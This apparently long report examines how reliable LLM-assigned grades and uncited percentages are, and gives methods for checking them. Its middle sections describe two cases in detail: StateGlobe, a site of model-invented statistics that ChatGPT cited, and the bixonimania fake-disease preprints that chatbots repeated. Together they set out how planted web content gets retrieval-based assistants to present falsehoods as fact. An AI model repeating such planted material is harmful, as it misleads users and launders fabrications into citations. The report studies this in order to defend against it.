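Researchers can also compare a model's grades with a later decision. *Style over Substance?* (2026) used 504 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored an accepted paper above a rejected one about 71% of the time (an AUROC of 0.71). Acceptance depends on human reviewers, though, so a model that imitated their tastes would do well even if those tastes were bad.

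Claude's scores were closer to the human reviewers' average than a single human reviewer's scores were on the same papers. This doesn't necessarily make Claude the better reviewer, because a score near the middle of the scale is never far from the average. The comparison therefore favours a model that gives middling scores over a person who gives high or low ones.

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) suggests that finer distinctions are harder for models. It tested three models on 300 ICLR papers, a third of them rejected, a third accepted as posters and a third accepted as talks, which are a higher honour than posters. All three models rated accepted papers above rejected ones, but none reproduced the difference between posters and talks that appeared in the human ratings.

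### Grades bunched in the middle

In Corsi's study, a difference of 10 points between two human marks corresponded to a difference of only 2.5 to 3 points between the models' marks. The combined mark was 11.6 points too high for assignments that staff had marked below 50, and 11.9 points too low for those at 70 or above.

A second human marker would, on average, give lower marks to the highest-marked assignments too, because some of those got a generous first marker. But the models also used less of the scale, and the spread of their marks was between 46% and 83% of the human spread. A prompt that warned them about this and told them to use the full range didn't make any of them more accurate.

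Staying near the middle is sensible for a marker that often can't tell good work from average work. Adding 3.9 points to all of Claude's marks to correct for its severity lowered its average error from 7.4 to 6.7 points. Also stretching the marks to match the spread of human marks raised the error to 7.6, because it enlarged the mistakes along with the real differences in quality.

The three models also erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with an expected 19% if their errors had been independent. Averaging their grades was no more accurate than using the best model's grades alone. Some of these shared errors may be errors in the human marks, since the team compared all three models with the same person's mark. Even so, a similar grade from a second model is only weak evidence that the first grade is accurate.

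Bunching was extreme in an older model, ChatGPT 4o-mini. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, gave it the titles and abstracts of 96,800 journal articles from Britain's national research assessment, which grades work from one to four stars, and asked how likely each grade was. More than half of the replies contained the same four percentages: 10% for one star, 20% for two, 40% for three and 30% for four. When they asked for a single grade instead, the articles with these percentages got three stars more than 90% of the time. The percentages were therefore a stock answer, like the 95% that Qwen3-32B attached to most of its answers, and did not match how the model graded the articles.

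*A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* (2025) cites an earlier finding that ChatGPT's grades match expert opinion best when it is given only the title and abstract, not the full article. The paper concludes that the model guesses a suitable score and doesn't really evaluate the research. The guesses still correlate with expert judgement, so they have some use for ranking.

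### Length, style and the model's own writing

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested whether models prefer longer answers by pairing 50 answers with versions that were about 2.8 times as long but no better. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. Llama 3.3-70B chose the longer version more often than the shorter one by 44 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so by 40. GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter version by 12 points. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five models tested mostly chose the complete one.

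Formatting had a larger effect than length. When given the same content in plain prose and in a version with headings and bullet points, four of the five models chose the formatted version by 40 to 76 points. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose it only slightly more than half the time.

These were choices between two texts, and models may grade a single text differently. In the student assignments, length and density of information raised human and model marks by similar amounts, but complex sentences raised only the model marks. Measurable features of the writing, together with the university, explained 32% to 37% of the variation in each model's marks but only 11% of the variation in the human marks.

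The evidence that models prefer their own writing is weaker than it first appeared. Earlier experiments counted a model as biased when it chose its own wrong answer over another model's right one. But a model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the model's own wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer and asked it to choose again (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*).

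On reading-comprehension questions, Llama 3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 33.5% and other models' wrong answers 7.6 points more, so it did not favour itself. Gemma 2 9B did favour itself on a test of helpfulness, by 22.9 points. Across all the experiments, controlling for how a model votes on other models' wrong answers accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The models were mostly small and from 2024 or earlier, so a newer model could be more or less biased when it grades its own pages.

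### The scale and the rubric

A model's grade can depend on the numbers on the scale as well as on the work. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) took grading instructions in which 5 meant excellent and reversed the numbers so that 1 meant excellent, keeping the descriptions of good and bad work the same. They converted the reversed scores back and compared how often these matched the original scores with how often the model gave the same score when it simply graded the work again.

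On summaries of news articles, GPT-5.4 repeated its score 86% of the time when the scale was unchanged and 82% when it was reversed. The rate fell from 98% to 81% for Gemma 4 31B and from 90% to 65% for GPT-4o-mini. Gemma was the most repeatable model on the unchanged scale but among the models most affected by the reversal, which is another reason not to confuse repeatability with good judgement.

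*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, reports an experiment in which GPT-5-mini graded the same answers on thirteen scales, with all scores converted to a range of 0 to 100. When compared with the scores given on a scale of 0 to 5, 14.2% differed by more than 10 points. Some of the scales were very odd, such as 0.74 to 1.48, but about 11% of scores differed by that much even on the ordinary scale of 0 to 100. Part of this is random variation, since GPT-5-mini repeated its own scores only 64% to 83% of the time in the reversal experiment.

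Scores were least reliable on scales that end in an awkward number. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, more than 80% of scores moved by over 10 points. The model may often have written a round 7 for excellent work, which converts to only 80 out of 100.

### When the model is replaced

A grade also depends on the version of the model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three open models score the same research proposals. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each one, so a reader of a single review would have no reason to suspect a problem. It also dropped 59% of the proposals that its predecessor had ranked in the top 30% from that group.

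The newer Qwen version was more lenient than the older one, and the result for Gemma was unclear, so newer models aren't reliably stricter. For both models, more than a third of the items in the top 30% changed between versions, although some would also change if the same version graded everything twice.

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models. In every pair, the two models differed in how severely they graded, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. If a school had switched models between two terms, its average could have fallen by 133 points even though the students wrote just as well as before.

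### 719 hypotheses, ten times each

A true-or-false verdict is a grade with only two values, and repeated verdicts show how consistency and accuracy can differ. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) collected 719 hypotheses from articles in nine marketing and management journals. They asked ChatGPT ten times whether each hypothesis was true, using GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025, and compared the replies with the articles' findings.

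| | GPT-3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 mini (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76.5% | 80% |
| Correct answers when the study did not support the hypothesis | 13.6% | 16.4% |
| Hypotheses with ten correct answers | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Hypotheses with ten wrong answers | 13.9% | 13.9% |

GPT-5 mini gave the same answer all ten times for 86.8% of the hypotheses, including the 13.9% it got wrong every time. Asking again would have exposed the 13.2% for which its answers varied, but not the consistent errors.

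Cicek and colleagues put the accuracy at 60% after adjusting for chance, and HealthDay (2026) reported that ChatGPT "scored 60%". The adjustment assumes that guessing would be right half the time:

(0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

But most of the hypotheses were true. If GPT-5 mini got 80% right overall but only 16.4% of the unsupported ones, then at least 76% of the hypotheses must have been supported, even if it got all of those right. Always answering "true" would therefore have scored at least 76%. Kappa calculated with these proportions is at most about 0.23, so GPT-5 mini's verdicts were much less informative than one would infer from the 60%.

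Both models are old or small by current standards, and a hypothesis that one study failed to support may still be true. The results are better evidence of a tendency to approve claims that sound like published findings than of how well today's largest models judge research.

### What a 63 can support

A model's grades are most useful for ranking work within one batch, when the same version graded everything on the same scale with the same instructions. Overly strict grading then affects all the work, so it matters little to the ranking. If marks roughly follow a bell curve, the rank correlations in Corsi's study imply that the best model would put two randomly chosen assignments in the same order as the human marker about 74% of the time at Cambridge and 65% at Manchester, compared with 50% by chance.

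Model grades are reliable enough to help an editor decide which of several hundred drafts to read first, but not to choose between two drafts with grades of 63 and 65, or to fail a student who is one point below the pass mark. Rankings near the top deserve particular caution because the models marked the best assignments too low and couldn't tell conference talks from posters.

A single "63/100" supports much weaker conclusions than a batch of grades from the same model. The models in Corsi's study gave average marks of about 60 to 62, so a 63 from one of them would mean ordinary work. A harsher or more lenient model might have given the same essay 41 or 85. The Longterm Wiki's quality grades have this problem, because the wiki publishes no human grades to compare them with.

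The grade is also more precise than the human marking scale allows. For marks in the 60s, all three universities let markers give only 62, 65 or 68, so no marker could have given a 63.

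## How an uncited number spreads and gains authority

A guessed percentage that stays in one chat can mislead one reader. Once somebody publishes it, search tools can find it, other writers can quote it, and later readers will see a figure with a source attached. In March 2026 Metehan Yesilyurt, who specialises in getting websites to appear in search results, tried this on a large scale.

### A website of invented statistics

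To build the website StateGlobe, Yesilyurt (2026, *I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10*) combined 300 topics, such as how companies divide their search marketing budgets, with 200 countries. A script asked GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model, to write a page for each combination. Every page had five "key statistics", three paragraphs of analysis and two questions with answers. The model produced all the pages in under half an hour for less than $10, or at least 30,000 statistics per dollar.

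The prompt asked for projections for 2026 based on industry trends. The site presented these as statistics, laid out in the style of the data company Statista, although nobody had surveyed anyone. The paragraphs of analysis may also have made the numbers more convincing. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites a finding by Steyvers and colleagues that longer explanations make people more confident in a model's answer, whether or not it is right.

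StateGlobe's homepage had a notice that a model had written the site. Yesilyurt hid this notice from crawlers, the programs that fetch pages for search engines and AI companies, by encoding it so that it appeared only when a browser ran a script. A person who followed a link straight to a page about Brazil would also have missed it. Gooen's warning about the Longterm Wiki can also be missed, though nobody hid it.

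GPTBot, which collects pages that OpenAI may use for training, made more than 29,000 requests in the first 12 hours. Any program can call itself GPTBot, so such counts need checking. Search Engine Journal's *81.8% Of My 'AI Assistant' Traffic Was Fake* describes a new site where only six of 33 visits made under the names of AI assistants really came from them. Yesilyurt compared visitors' network addresses with the lists that OpenAI publishes, and stopped counting visitors as OpenAI's bots if their addresses didn't match.

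Even Yesilyurt's own account uses the same figure for two different periods. During one three-hour period, GPTBot made over 5,200 requests and Google's main crawler made 11, a ratio of about 470 to 1. In the conclusions, Yesilyurt gives that ratio for the first 24 hours.

### Seven months later

Yesilyurt reported the results in October 2026 in a post for the company Peec AI. *Publier de fausses statistiques pour être cité dans les LLM* quotes the post at length in French. Google had removed nearly all of the pages from its index within a month, but ChatGPT was still citing them in October. More than 330 other domains linked to StateGlobe, including those of Shopify, DHL and the web host Bluehost. Since March, people had come to the site from ChatGPT more than 10,000 times.

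According to Yesilyurt, an academic paper, an Indian business publication and a report by a community of Canadian influencers cited StateGlobe, and Qatar's largest financial group used it in a financial analysis. Yesilyurt calls this "citation laundering". A random number on a new website has no credibility, but the next person may find it in a bank's report, cited to a source.

Peec AI sells software that shows marketing teams how visible their brands are in answers from ChatGPT and similar systems. Yesilyurt joined the company in June, after building the site. The results deserve some caution, because a story about a website that does well in ChatGPT after Google has dropped it is good advertising for Peec AI's software. However, Yesilyurt presents the results as research and advises against copying the method.

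Some of the results are also weaker than they look. The count of 330 linking domains includes sites that link for any reason, and some may have no human editor. Yesilyurt reports that StateGlobe came second only to Statista in visibility, but this ranking comes from Peec's own tool and a few searches that Yesilyurt chose. But the 10,000 visits leave out everyone who read a StateGlobe figure in an answer without clicking the link, and the 330 domains leave out writers who used a figure without linking to it.

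The two accounts differ on the site's size, model and cost. In March the site had 60,000 pages written by GPT-4.1 nano for under $10, while the October version has more than 50,000 pages written by GPT-4.1 for about $50. This doesn't affect the main result, but anyone quoting the cost should say which account it comes from.

### Why ChatGPT kept using it

Yesilyurt describes ChatGPT as rewriting a question into several narrower searches, gathering pages from its search sources and its own cache, reordering them and opening a few, rather than simply taking Google's top ten results. A page can do well at every step without being accurate, as long as it closely matches the search.

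StateGlobe's page titles closely matched the questions people asked. For example, someone who asks what share of marketing budgets in Brazil is spent on search engines may find no proper survey, but StateGlobe had a page with almost exactly that title. An invented smoking rate for Brazil, by contrast, would have had to compete with official statistics.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a small study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, similarly concludes that chatbots sometimes refer to Kremlin-linked websites more because of gaps in the available information than because of deliberate manipulation of the models. When the Guardian tested ChatGPT, it likewise found that unreliable material from Grokipedia appeared mainly in answers on obscure topics, according to bzh.life's summary, *ChatGPT почав використовувати Grokipedia Ілона Маска як джерело*.

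A single page can be enough. A BBC journalist published a blog post of invented facts, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews soon repeated them as true, according to OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026). (A model wrote that summary too, as its label makes clear.)

People often ask a model for a number because they can't find one. If they publish the model's uncited estimate, it may be the only figure on the subject, so others who search for one would find that estimate and have little to check it against.

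### An invented disease

The StateGlobe results come mostly from the person who ran the experiment. Journalists have more closely examined a similar case involving a disease rather than a statistic. The Nature article *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team uploaded two fake studies in early 2024 to a preprint server, where researchers post papers before peer review. The studies described bixonimania, a skin condition supposedly caused by looking at screens and rubbing the eyes too much.

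The team made the hoax easy to spot. One of the papers stated that "this entire paper is made up", and the hoax included references to *Star Trek*, *The Simpsons* and *The Lord of the Rings*. Chatbots still repeated the claims within weeks. In April 2024, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini attributed it to too much blue light.

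Some of these replies were to direct questions about bixonimania, which can lead a model to treat the disease as real. Others were to people who asked about discoloured eyelids without mentioning bixonimania. The second group is more worrying, because someone who asks only about symptoms has no reason to suspect a hoax and may have a real condition that needs treatment.

An invented name is useful for tracing how a claim spreads. Anyone who has heard of bixonimania must have heard of it, directly or indirectly, from Osmanovic Thunström's team. But a "43%" in a marketing report could come from StateGlobe, a genuine survey or another model's guess, and without a link, readers can't tell which from the number alone.

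Peer-reviewed papers then cited the fake studies. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that Nature contacted a journal about papers that mentioned bixonimania, and the journal published a retraction notice. The notice acknowledged three irrelevant references, including "one reference to a fictitious disease".

A check for made-up references would not have caught this. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes a search for references whose titles match no existing publication. About one in 2,828 papers had at least one such reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The bixonimania studies were real documents with made-up contents, and StateGlobe is a real website. A citation to either would pass this check, so the share of papers with an invented source is higher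 than this review could measure.

Both fake studies are no longer on the server, but ChatGPT's answers about the disease were still inconsistent in 2026. Its first answer to Nature described bixonimania as probably a made-up or fringe label, but an answer a few days later described the disease as real. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at providing safe and accurate medical information. That may be true in general, and press coverage of the hoax should make this mistake rarer.

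### From guess to citation

Together, the two cases cover most of the steps by which a guess becomes a cited figure, but some steps are better supported than others.

| Step | StateGlobe | Bixonimania |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody publishes an invention | Documented by its maker | Documented by its makers |
| Crawlers collect it | Documented in server records | Inferred from the chatbots' replies |
| A chatbot presents it as fact | Reported by Yesilyurt, with visitor counts | Documented in quoted replies |
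| Other writers cite it | Reported by Yesilyurt | Documented, with a retraction notice |
| Those writers found it through a chatbot | Inferred | Inferred |
| A later model learns it in training | Feared, not shown | Not shown |

The writers may have found their citations without a chatbot. The scientists who cited bixonimania probably hadn't read the papers carefully, since the text reveals that they are a joke, but they could have copied the reference from another article. Someone who cited StateGlobe in March could have found it on Google, which had not yet removed it.

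People worry most about these numbers entering training data, because a later model could then repeat a guess by GPT-4.1 without any link to a page. Yesilyurt raises this only as a risk and hopes it hasn't happened. GPTBot's visits show that OpenAI collected the pages, but a company may discard much of what it collects before training. The chatbots that repeated bixonimania within weeks probably found it through web search, since training and releasing a new model usually takes longer.

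This step would be hard to test. If a future OpenAI model, with its web search switched off, gives the same figure for Brazilian marketing budgets as StateGlobe, it may have learned the figure from the site, or it may have guessed it the same way GPT-4.1 nano did. A fair test would also need to ask models trained before March 2026 the same question and see whether the newer ones match StateGlobe more often.

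### Ten sources or ten copies

Finding a number in several places is good evidence only if the places got it independently. Suppose a reader thinks that a figure is as likely to be right as wrong, which is odds of 1 to 1. A source then gives the same figure. If sources like this one are three times as likely to give the figure when it is right as when it is wrong, the odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. Another independent source of the same quality triples the odds again, to 9 to 1. After ten, they are

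3¹⁰ = 59,049 to 1,

or about 99.998%.

Now suppose that nine of the ten copied the figure from the remaining one. They would have copied it whether it was right or wrong, so finding it there leaves the odds as they were. In the calculation each copy multiplies them by 1:

3 × 1⁹ = 3 to 1.

The reader should therefore still be 75% sure. If the figure had seemed doubtful at first, with a 10% chance of being right, the starting odds would be 1 to 9. Ten independent sources would raise those odds to 6,561 to 1, but ten copies would raise them only to 1 to 3, a 25% chance, so the figure would still probably be wrong.

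Real cases can fall between these extremes, because some writers check what they copy. If each of the nine would always repeat a right figure but would catch a wrong one 20% of the time, each copy multiplies the odds by 1/0.8 = 1.25. The result is

3 × 1.25⁹ ≈ 22 to 1.

That is much better than 3 to 1, but it assumes that the nine checked independently and that the reader would have heard if any of them had rejected the figure. On the web, people who reject a number usually don't mention it. Suppose 1,000 writers come across a wrong figure and each has a 2% chance of using it. About 20 will publish it, and a reader who finds those 20 won't see the other 980. If the figure were right and each writer had a 2.5% chance of using it, about 25 would publish it. Few people could tell these two cases apart from a search.

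Even if the academic paper, the Qatari bank, the Indian publication and the influencers' report had all used the same StateGlobe figure, they would count as only one source. That source is a small model's guess, which probably deserves less weight than the factor of three in the example. The 40–60% cut in evaluation time, repeated on several pages of the Longterm Wiki's sites, has the same problem on a smaller scale.

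Separate guesses by different models are not copies, but they aren't independent either, because the models tend to make the same errors. If n guesses are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent guesses. With ten guesses and a correlation of 0.9, at the low end of what Zou and Liu found for Claude and Gemini, this comes to 10/9.1, or about 1.1. Someone who asked ten models and got ten similar percentages would have learned little more than from the first. Zou and Liu's correlations come from one kind of task, the effects of features in a regression, and could be lower for other questions.

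### Multiplying guesses

Many published estimates are products of several guesses, like the Longterm Wiki's estimates of its own value. Suppose a project succeeds only if five things go right, and a model gives each of them an 80% chance. The chance of success is then

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

If the true chance of each is 65%, the result should have been

0.65⁵ ≈ 0.12.

Each guess was 15 percentage points too high, about as far off as GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence in the agent test. This made the product nearly three times too high, though most readers wouldn't consider 80% badly wrong when the truth is 65%. If the true chances were 95%, the product would be 77%. So when five guesses of 80% are each within 15 points of the truth, the true product could be anywhere from 12% to 77%.

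Those are the extremes, where all five guesses are wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, they would partly cancel. With a typical error of 15 points in each factor, the typical error in the product would be roughly

0.33 × √5 × (0.15 / 0.8) ≈ 0.14,

or 14 points. This is the usual defence of multiplying rough guesses, and it is a reasonable one when five different people or datasets supply the numbers. It is weaker when one model supplies all five, because a model that is too optimistic about the first step is likely to be too optimistic about the others. ChatGPT's probabilities for the open conjectures are an example. They were too high in every band, so multiplying several of them would have made the overestimate worse.

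Multiplying is also correct only if each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones have. Suppose all five steps of a project depend on the same donor, and each will succeed if the donor pays and fail if not. If the donor has an 80% chance of paying, each step has an 80% chance of success, and so does the whole project. Multiplying the five numbers would give 33%, which is far too low. So an estimate made by multiplying guesses can be too low as well as too high, and the product alone doesn't show which.

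Writers who quote an estimate usually want only the result, so they omit the factors used to calculate it. The next reader sees "a 33% chance of success", or even 32.8%, which looks like a measurement, and has no way to recalculate it.

### From a number to a word and back

A number can also change as it spreads when someone replaces it with a word. A journalist might write "likely" instead of 70%, and a model filling in a table later has to turn "likely" back into a percentage, which may not be 70%.

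*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* asked 19 models what percentages they associate with eleven such words and compared their answers with people's answers from 20 older studies. The models ranked the words in the same order as people. They agreed with people on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave somewhat higher percentages for most of the other words. The table shows the combined percentages for pairs of opposite words, which would ideally total 100%.

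| Pair of words | Total for models | Total for people |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible and certain | 100% | 98% |
| Very unlikely and very likely | 96% | 93% |
| Improbable and probable | 91% | 84% |
| Unlikely and likely | 96% | 85% |

Suppose an author believes a merger has a 70% chance of going through. One newspaper reports that it is likely to succeed, and another that it is unlikely to fail. If people turn "likely" and "unlikely" back into numbers, their average chances of success and failure will add up to about 85%, rather than the author's 100%. The models' totals are closer to 100% than people's are.

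Models and people disagree most over the word "possible". The average was about 51% for the models and about 37% for people, but hardly anyone gives a number near 37%, since people tend to choose one near zero or near 50%. It is normal for a writer to call a 5% risk "possible", but a model that reads the sentence may well take it to mean 50%.

Turning a percentage into a phrase and back loses some precision because there are fewer phrases than percentages. Suppose a writer divides the scale from 0 to 100% evenly among seven phrases, and a reader takes the middle of each range. Each phrase then covers about 14 percentage points, and the reader's number is off by a quarter of that on average, or 3.6 points. With only three phrases, the average error is 8.3 points. These figures are the best case, in which the writer and reader use exactly the same ranges.

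To compare models, the same study gave each one a random number from 0 to 100, asked for a suitable word and then, in a separate query, asked what number that word stood for. Each model did this 150 times. Most models returned numbers reasonably close to the originals, but the results of a few were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested in more detail how models turn probabilities into words. They gave nine models simulated predictions about floods, cancer, restaurants and other subjects, each as a list of 100 probabilities scattered around a central value. For each list, the models had to choose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain".

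GPT-5.4 always chose the same phrase for the same central value. The midpoints of the ranges that experts assign to those phrases were on average 8 percentage points from the true values. Most of the other models were off by 24 to 41 points and tended to make events sound more likely than they were. Nearly all of these were small open models, so GPT-5.4 is the better guide to what people get from a leading chatbot. But GPT-5.4 had seven phrases for ten central values, so it described some different probabilities the same way.

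The models were much worse at putting into words how certain a prediction was. Some of the simulated predictions were as precise as an estimate from 50 observations and others as precise as one from 950, but the models described nearly all of them with a few moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 out of 1 on this task, compared with 0.96 on likelihood. Under a different definition of certainty it scored 0.57, still far below its likelihood score. Giving the models the exact central value and number of observations didn't help, so the difficulty seems to lie in choosing the words. If a model rewrites "30%, based on 50 cases" in plain language, a reader probably won't be able to tell that the figure was based on 50 cases.

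Errors can also multiply when a model converts words into percentages. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for any chance from 66% to 100%, a range with a midpoint of 83%. Suppose an article calls each of five steps likely, and each has a 70% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones succeed. The true chance that all five succeed is 0.7⁵, or 17%. A model that reads each "likely" as 83% and multiplies will get 39%, even though nobody made an obvious mistake.

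A model's own opinion may also affect the percentage it gives for a word like "likely". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites an experiment by Belem and colleagues in which models gave the same word a higher percentage when they believed the statement it described than when they didn't. People did this too, but much less. If an analyst calls a merger "likely" and a model that expects it to fail turns the word into 60%, the table will show the analyst's name next to a number that is partly the model's guess.

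## How to check an uncited percentage or grade

Few uncited estimates are worth a full check. Someone who reads in passing that an appeal is 70% likely to succeed can discount the number, but should spend some time checking it before paying a lawyer because of it. The table lists six checks, roughly from quickest to slowest, though a search for a source can take two minutes or a day.

| Check | Cost | What it can reveal | What it misses |
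|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what kind of number it is | A minute's thought | Claims that nothing could settle | Whether the number is right |
| Trace it to an origin | Minutes to a day | A real source, or a garbled version of one | Sources that the search didn't reach |
| Compare it with a base rate | Minutes | Large errors | Whether this case is an exception |
| Ask the model again | Ten or twenty short queries | Dependence on chance and wording | Errors that the model makes every time |
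| Test it against related probabilities | A few more queries | A minimum size for the error | Numbers that are consistent but wrong |
| Score a batch against outcomes | Days of work, or years of waiting | The model's record on that kind of claim | Its record on other kinds |

The first check is to rewrite the claim so that a stranger could settle whether it is true. A forecast needs a date and an outcome, and a statistic needs a population and a way of measuring. The Longterm Wiki's 20% for the claim that information changes funders' behaviour can't be rewritten this way. Later checks can still expose inconsistency in such a number, but they can't show that it is right, so it is best read as a word such as "unlikely". For a grade, the equivalent check is to find out which other works the same model graded, because a 63 means little without that comparison.

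### Tracing a claim about energy labels

A Longterm Wiki page on verification gives a comprehension rate of 70–80% for energy labels graded A to G, and 55–65% for labels with grades up to A+++. It lists no reference. Surveys can measure how many people understand a label, so a source could exist.

The energy labels on fridges and washing machines in European shops began using an A to G scale in the 1990s. By 2010 so many products had reached the top grade that the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ for several appliances, and the new labels came into use in late 2011. Televisions got a new label that still ran from A to G. In March 2021 the EU put the main household appliances back on an A to G scale.

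The closest match is *The new energy label* (2013), by Waide, Watson and colleagues. In November and December 2011, they showed labels to 125 people in ten European cities, in interviews and focus groups. In the harder test, people had to rank four fridges or four televisions by efficiency. The most efficient model didn't always use the least electricity, because the models differed in size.

The European Commission's *Consumer Survey on Graphic Layouts for the Community Energy Label* (2009) is much larger, with 8,000 face-to-face interviews in eight countries. It tested three possible designs before the EU chose one. Each third of the sample answered the comprehension questions about a different design.

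| | A to G | With plus classes |
|---|---|---|
| The wiki's claim | 70–80% | 55–65% |
| Waide and colleagues: found the most efficient of four | 78% | 73% |
| Same test: found the least efficient | 71% | 63% |
| Same test: ranked all four correctly | 47% | 55% |
| European Commission, 2009: understood the label | 72% | 73% |

Neither study supports the gap. Waide and colleagues call the results for the two scales "statistically inseparable", and on the full ranking the plus classes did better. If the true rates had been 75% and 60%, the midpoints of the wiki's ranges, their study would have had about a three-in-four chance of detecting the difference. The Commission's survey had more than 2,600 people per design and found a one-point difference in the other direction. Its slides don't define what counted as understanding, but the survey used the same standard for both scales.

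In these studies, the television results of 71% and 78% fit the wiki's upper range, and two fridge results, 55% and 63%, fit the lower one. Somebody could get the wiki's claim by combining these four results and leaving out the 73% for fridges and the 47% for televisions. In the Commission's survey, 65% understood the third design, which labelled the best products "A-20%", "A-40%" and so on, and a careless reader could mistake that figure for a result about the plus classes. Both explanations are guesses, and ranges ten points wide are easy to match by accident.

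ANEC's *Recognising A-G* (2008), a summary of a survey for consumer groups and British public bodies, shows how easily that can happen. Between 70% and 80% of people in each of seven countries found an A to G label easier to understand than one numbered from 9 to 3. The wiki gives the same range, but these people were stating a preference between two designs, neither of which had plus classes. When asked which letter marked the most efficient product, 97% to 99% of the same people chose A.

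Other studies did find that the plus classes influence buyers less. Heinzle and Wüstenhagen (2010) showed half of their participants the existing television label and half the proposed one, and found that A to G had more effect on what people chose. In Waide and colleagues' focus groups, 45% would accept nothing below an A for a television, while only 15% insisted on A+++ for a fridge. The full report on that research, *The New European Energy Label* (Waide and Watson, 2013), concludes that dividing up the A class made the label less motivating. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2015) reports that consumers could understand the extended scale but would pay less for efficiency under it, because the step from A+ to A+++ impressed them less than the step from C to A.

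Even official documents can miss this distinction. The European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026) describes the old label as "less well understood", but the evidence it cites is a study of how much people would pay for top-rated fridges. A model trained on many such sentences might well give a figure for a gap in comprehension when asked to quantify the label's problem.

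The search found no study that reports the wiki's two ranges. The most promising remaining source is London Economics' 141-page *Study on the impact of the energy label* (2014), which covers both understanding and purchases. The impact assessment cites it as evidence that people could understand the extended scale, which makes a gap of 15 points less likely but doesn't rule it out. Alborzi, Schmitz and Stamminger's *Consumers' Comprehension of the EU Energy Label for Washing Machines* reports on a 2015 survey in eleven countries. Washing machines had plus classes by then, so that survey could be the source of the lower range at most.

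A failed search is evidence against a source, and its strength depends on how good the search was. Suppose an editor starts out thinking that the claim is as likely as not to have a source, and that a search like this one would find an existing source 80% of the time. After the search fails, the chance that there is a source is

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%.

The editor still shouldn't write that nobody has ever measured such a gap. But the editor can now write, citing two sources, that people understood the two scales about equally well, though the A to G scale did more to make them buy efficient products. The trace was worth doing because asking Claude more questions would not have justified that correction.

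### Comparing with a base rate

A forecast usually has no source to find, but similar cases often do. A reader can then work out how much special evidence the forecast needs. Suppose one in ten projects of some kind succeeds, and a page gives a new project a 70% chance. The base rate is odds of 1 to 9, and the page's figure is odds of 7 to 3. Dividing one by the other gives

(7/3) / (1/9) = 21.

The page's figure is reasonable only if this project has some feature that is 21 times as common among projects that succeed as among those that fail. An experienced team is probably not evidence that strong, but a signed contract with a customer might be.

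The base rate has to come from somewhere other than the model, or the check only compares one guess with another. The rate also depends on which group of projects is used, so it helps to try two or three groups. If justifying the 70% takes evidence of 21 to 1 with one group and 15 to 1 with another, the choice hardly matters and the 70% looks too high. If the second group gives 2 to 1, the check mainly shows that the answer depends on which projects are really similar.

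### Asking again

A model's second answer is informative only if the first can't influence it. The question should be repeated in a new conversation and leave out the figure being checked, since even an irrelevant figure such as 70% can distort the probabilities a model gives. Web search should also be off, because the model may otherwise find the page with the uncited estimate and repeat it, which would look like confirmation.

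Asking the model the same question ten times in one wording, and ten more times across several others, including some that ask about the opposite outcome, will expose most instability. If the answers run from 40% to 80%, the published "63%" should carry no more weight than "could go either way". A narrow range is harder to interpret. It slightly understates how much the model's answers vary, because the next answer has up to a 2 in 11 chance of falling outside the range of the first ten. It also doesn't reveal errors that the model makes every time, such as the hypotheses that GPT-5 mini got wrong in all ten attempts.

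Repeating the question also tests only the model that answers it. If the page doesn't name the model that produced its number, a reader who asks today's Claude learns only what that version would write, which may differ a good deal from what an older one wrote.

In the same conversations, it takes little effort to also ask for related probabilities, such as the chance of the event under two different conditions, and to check the answers for contradictions.

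### Why a second model adds little

Asking a different model feels like getting a second opinion. How much it helps depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two models is right about 70% of yes-or-no claims of some kind. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. When they agreed, they would be right

0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 84%

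of the time, which is a real improvement on 70%.

Now suppose that whenever one model is wrong, the other is wrong too 80% of the time. Both are then wrong 24% of the time and both right 64%, and their agreement means

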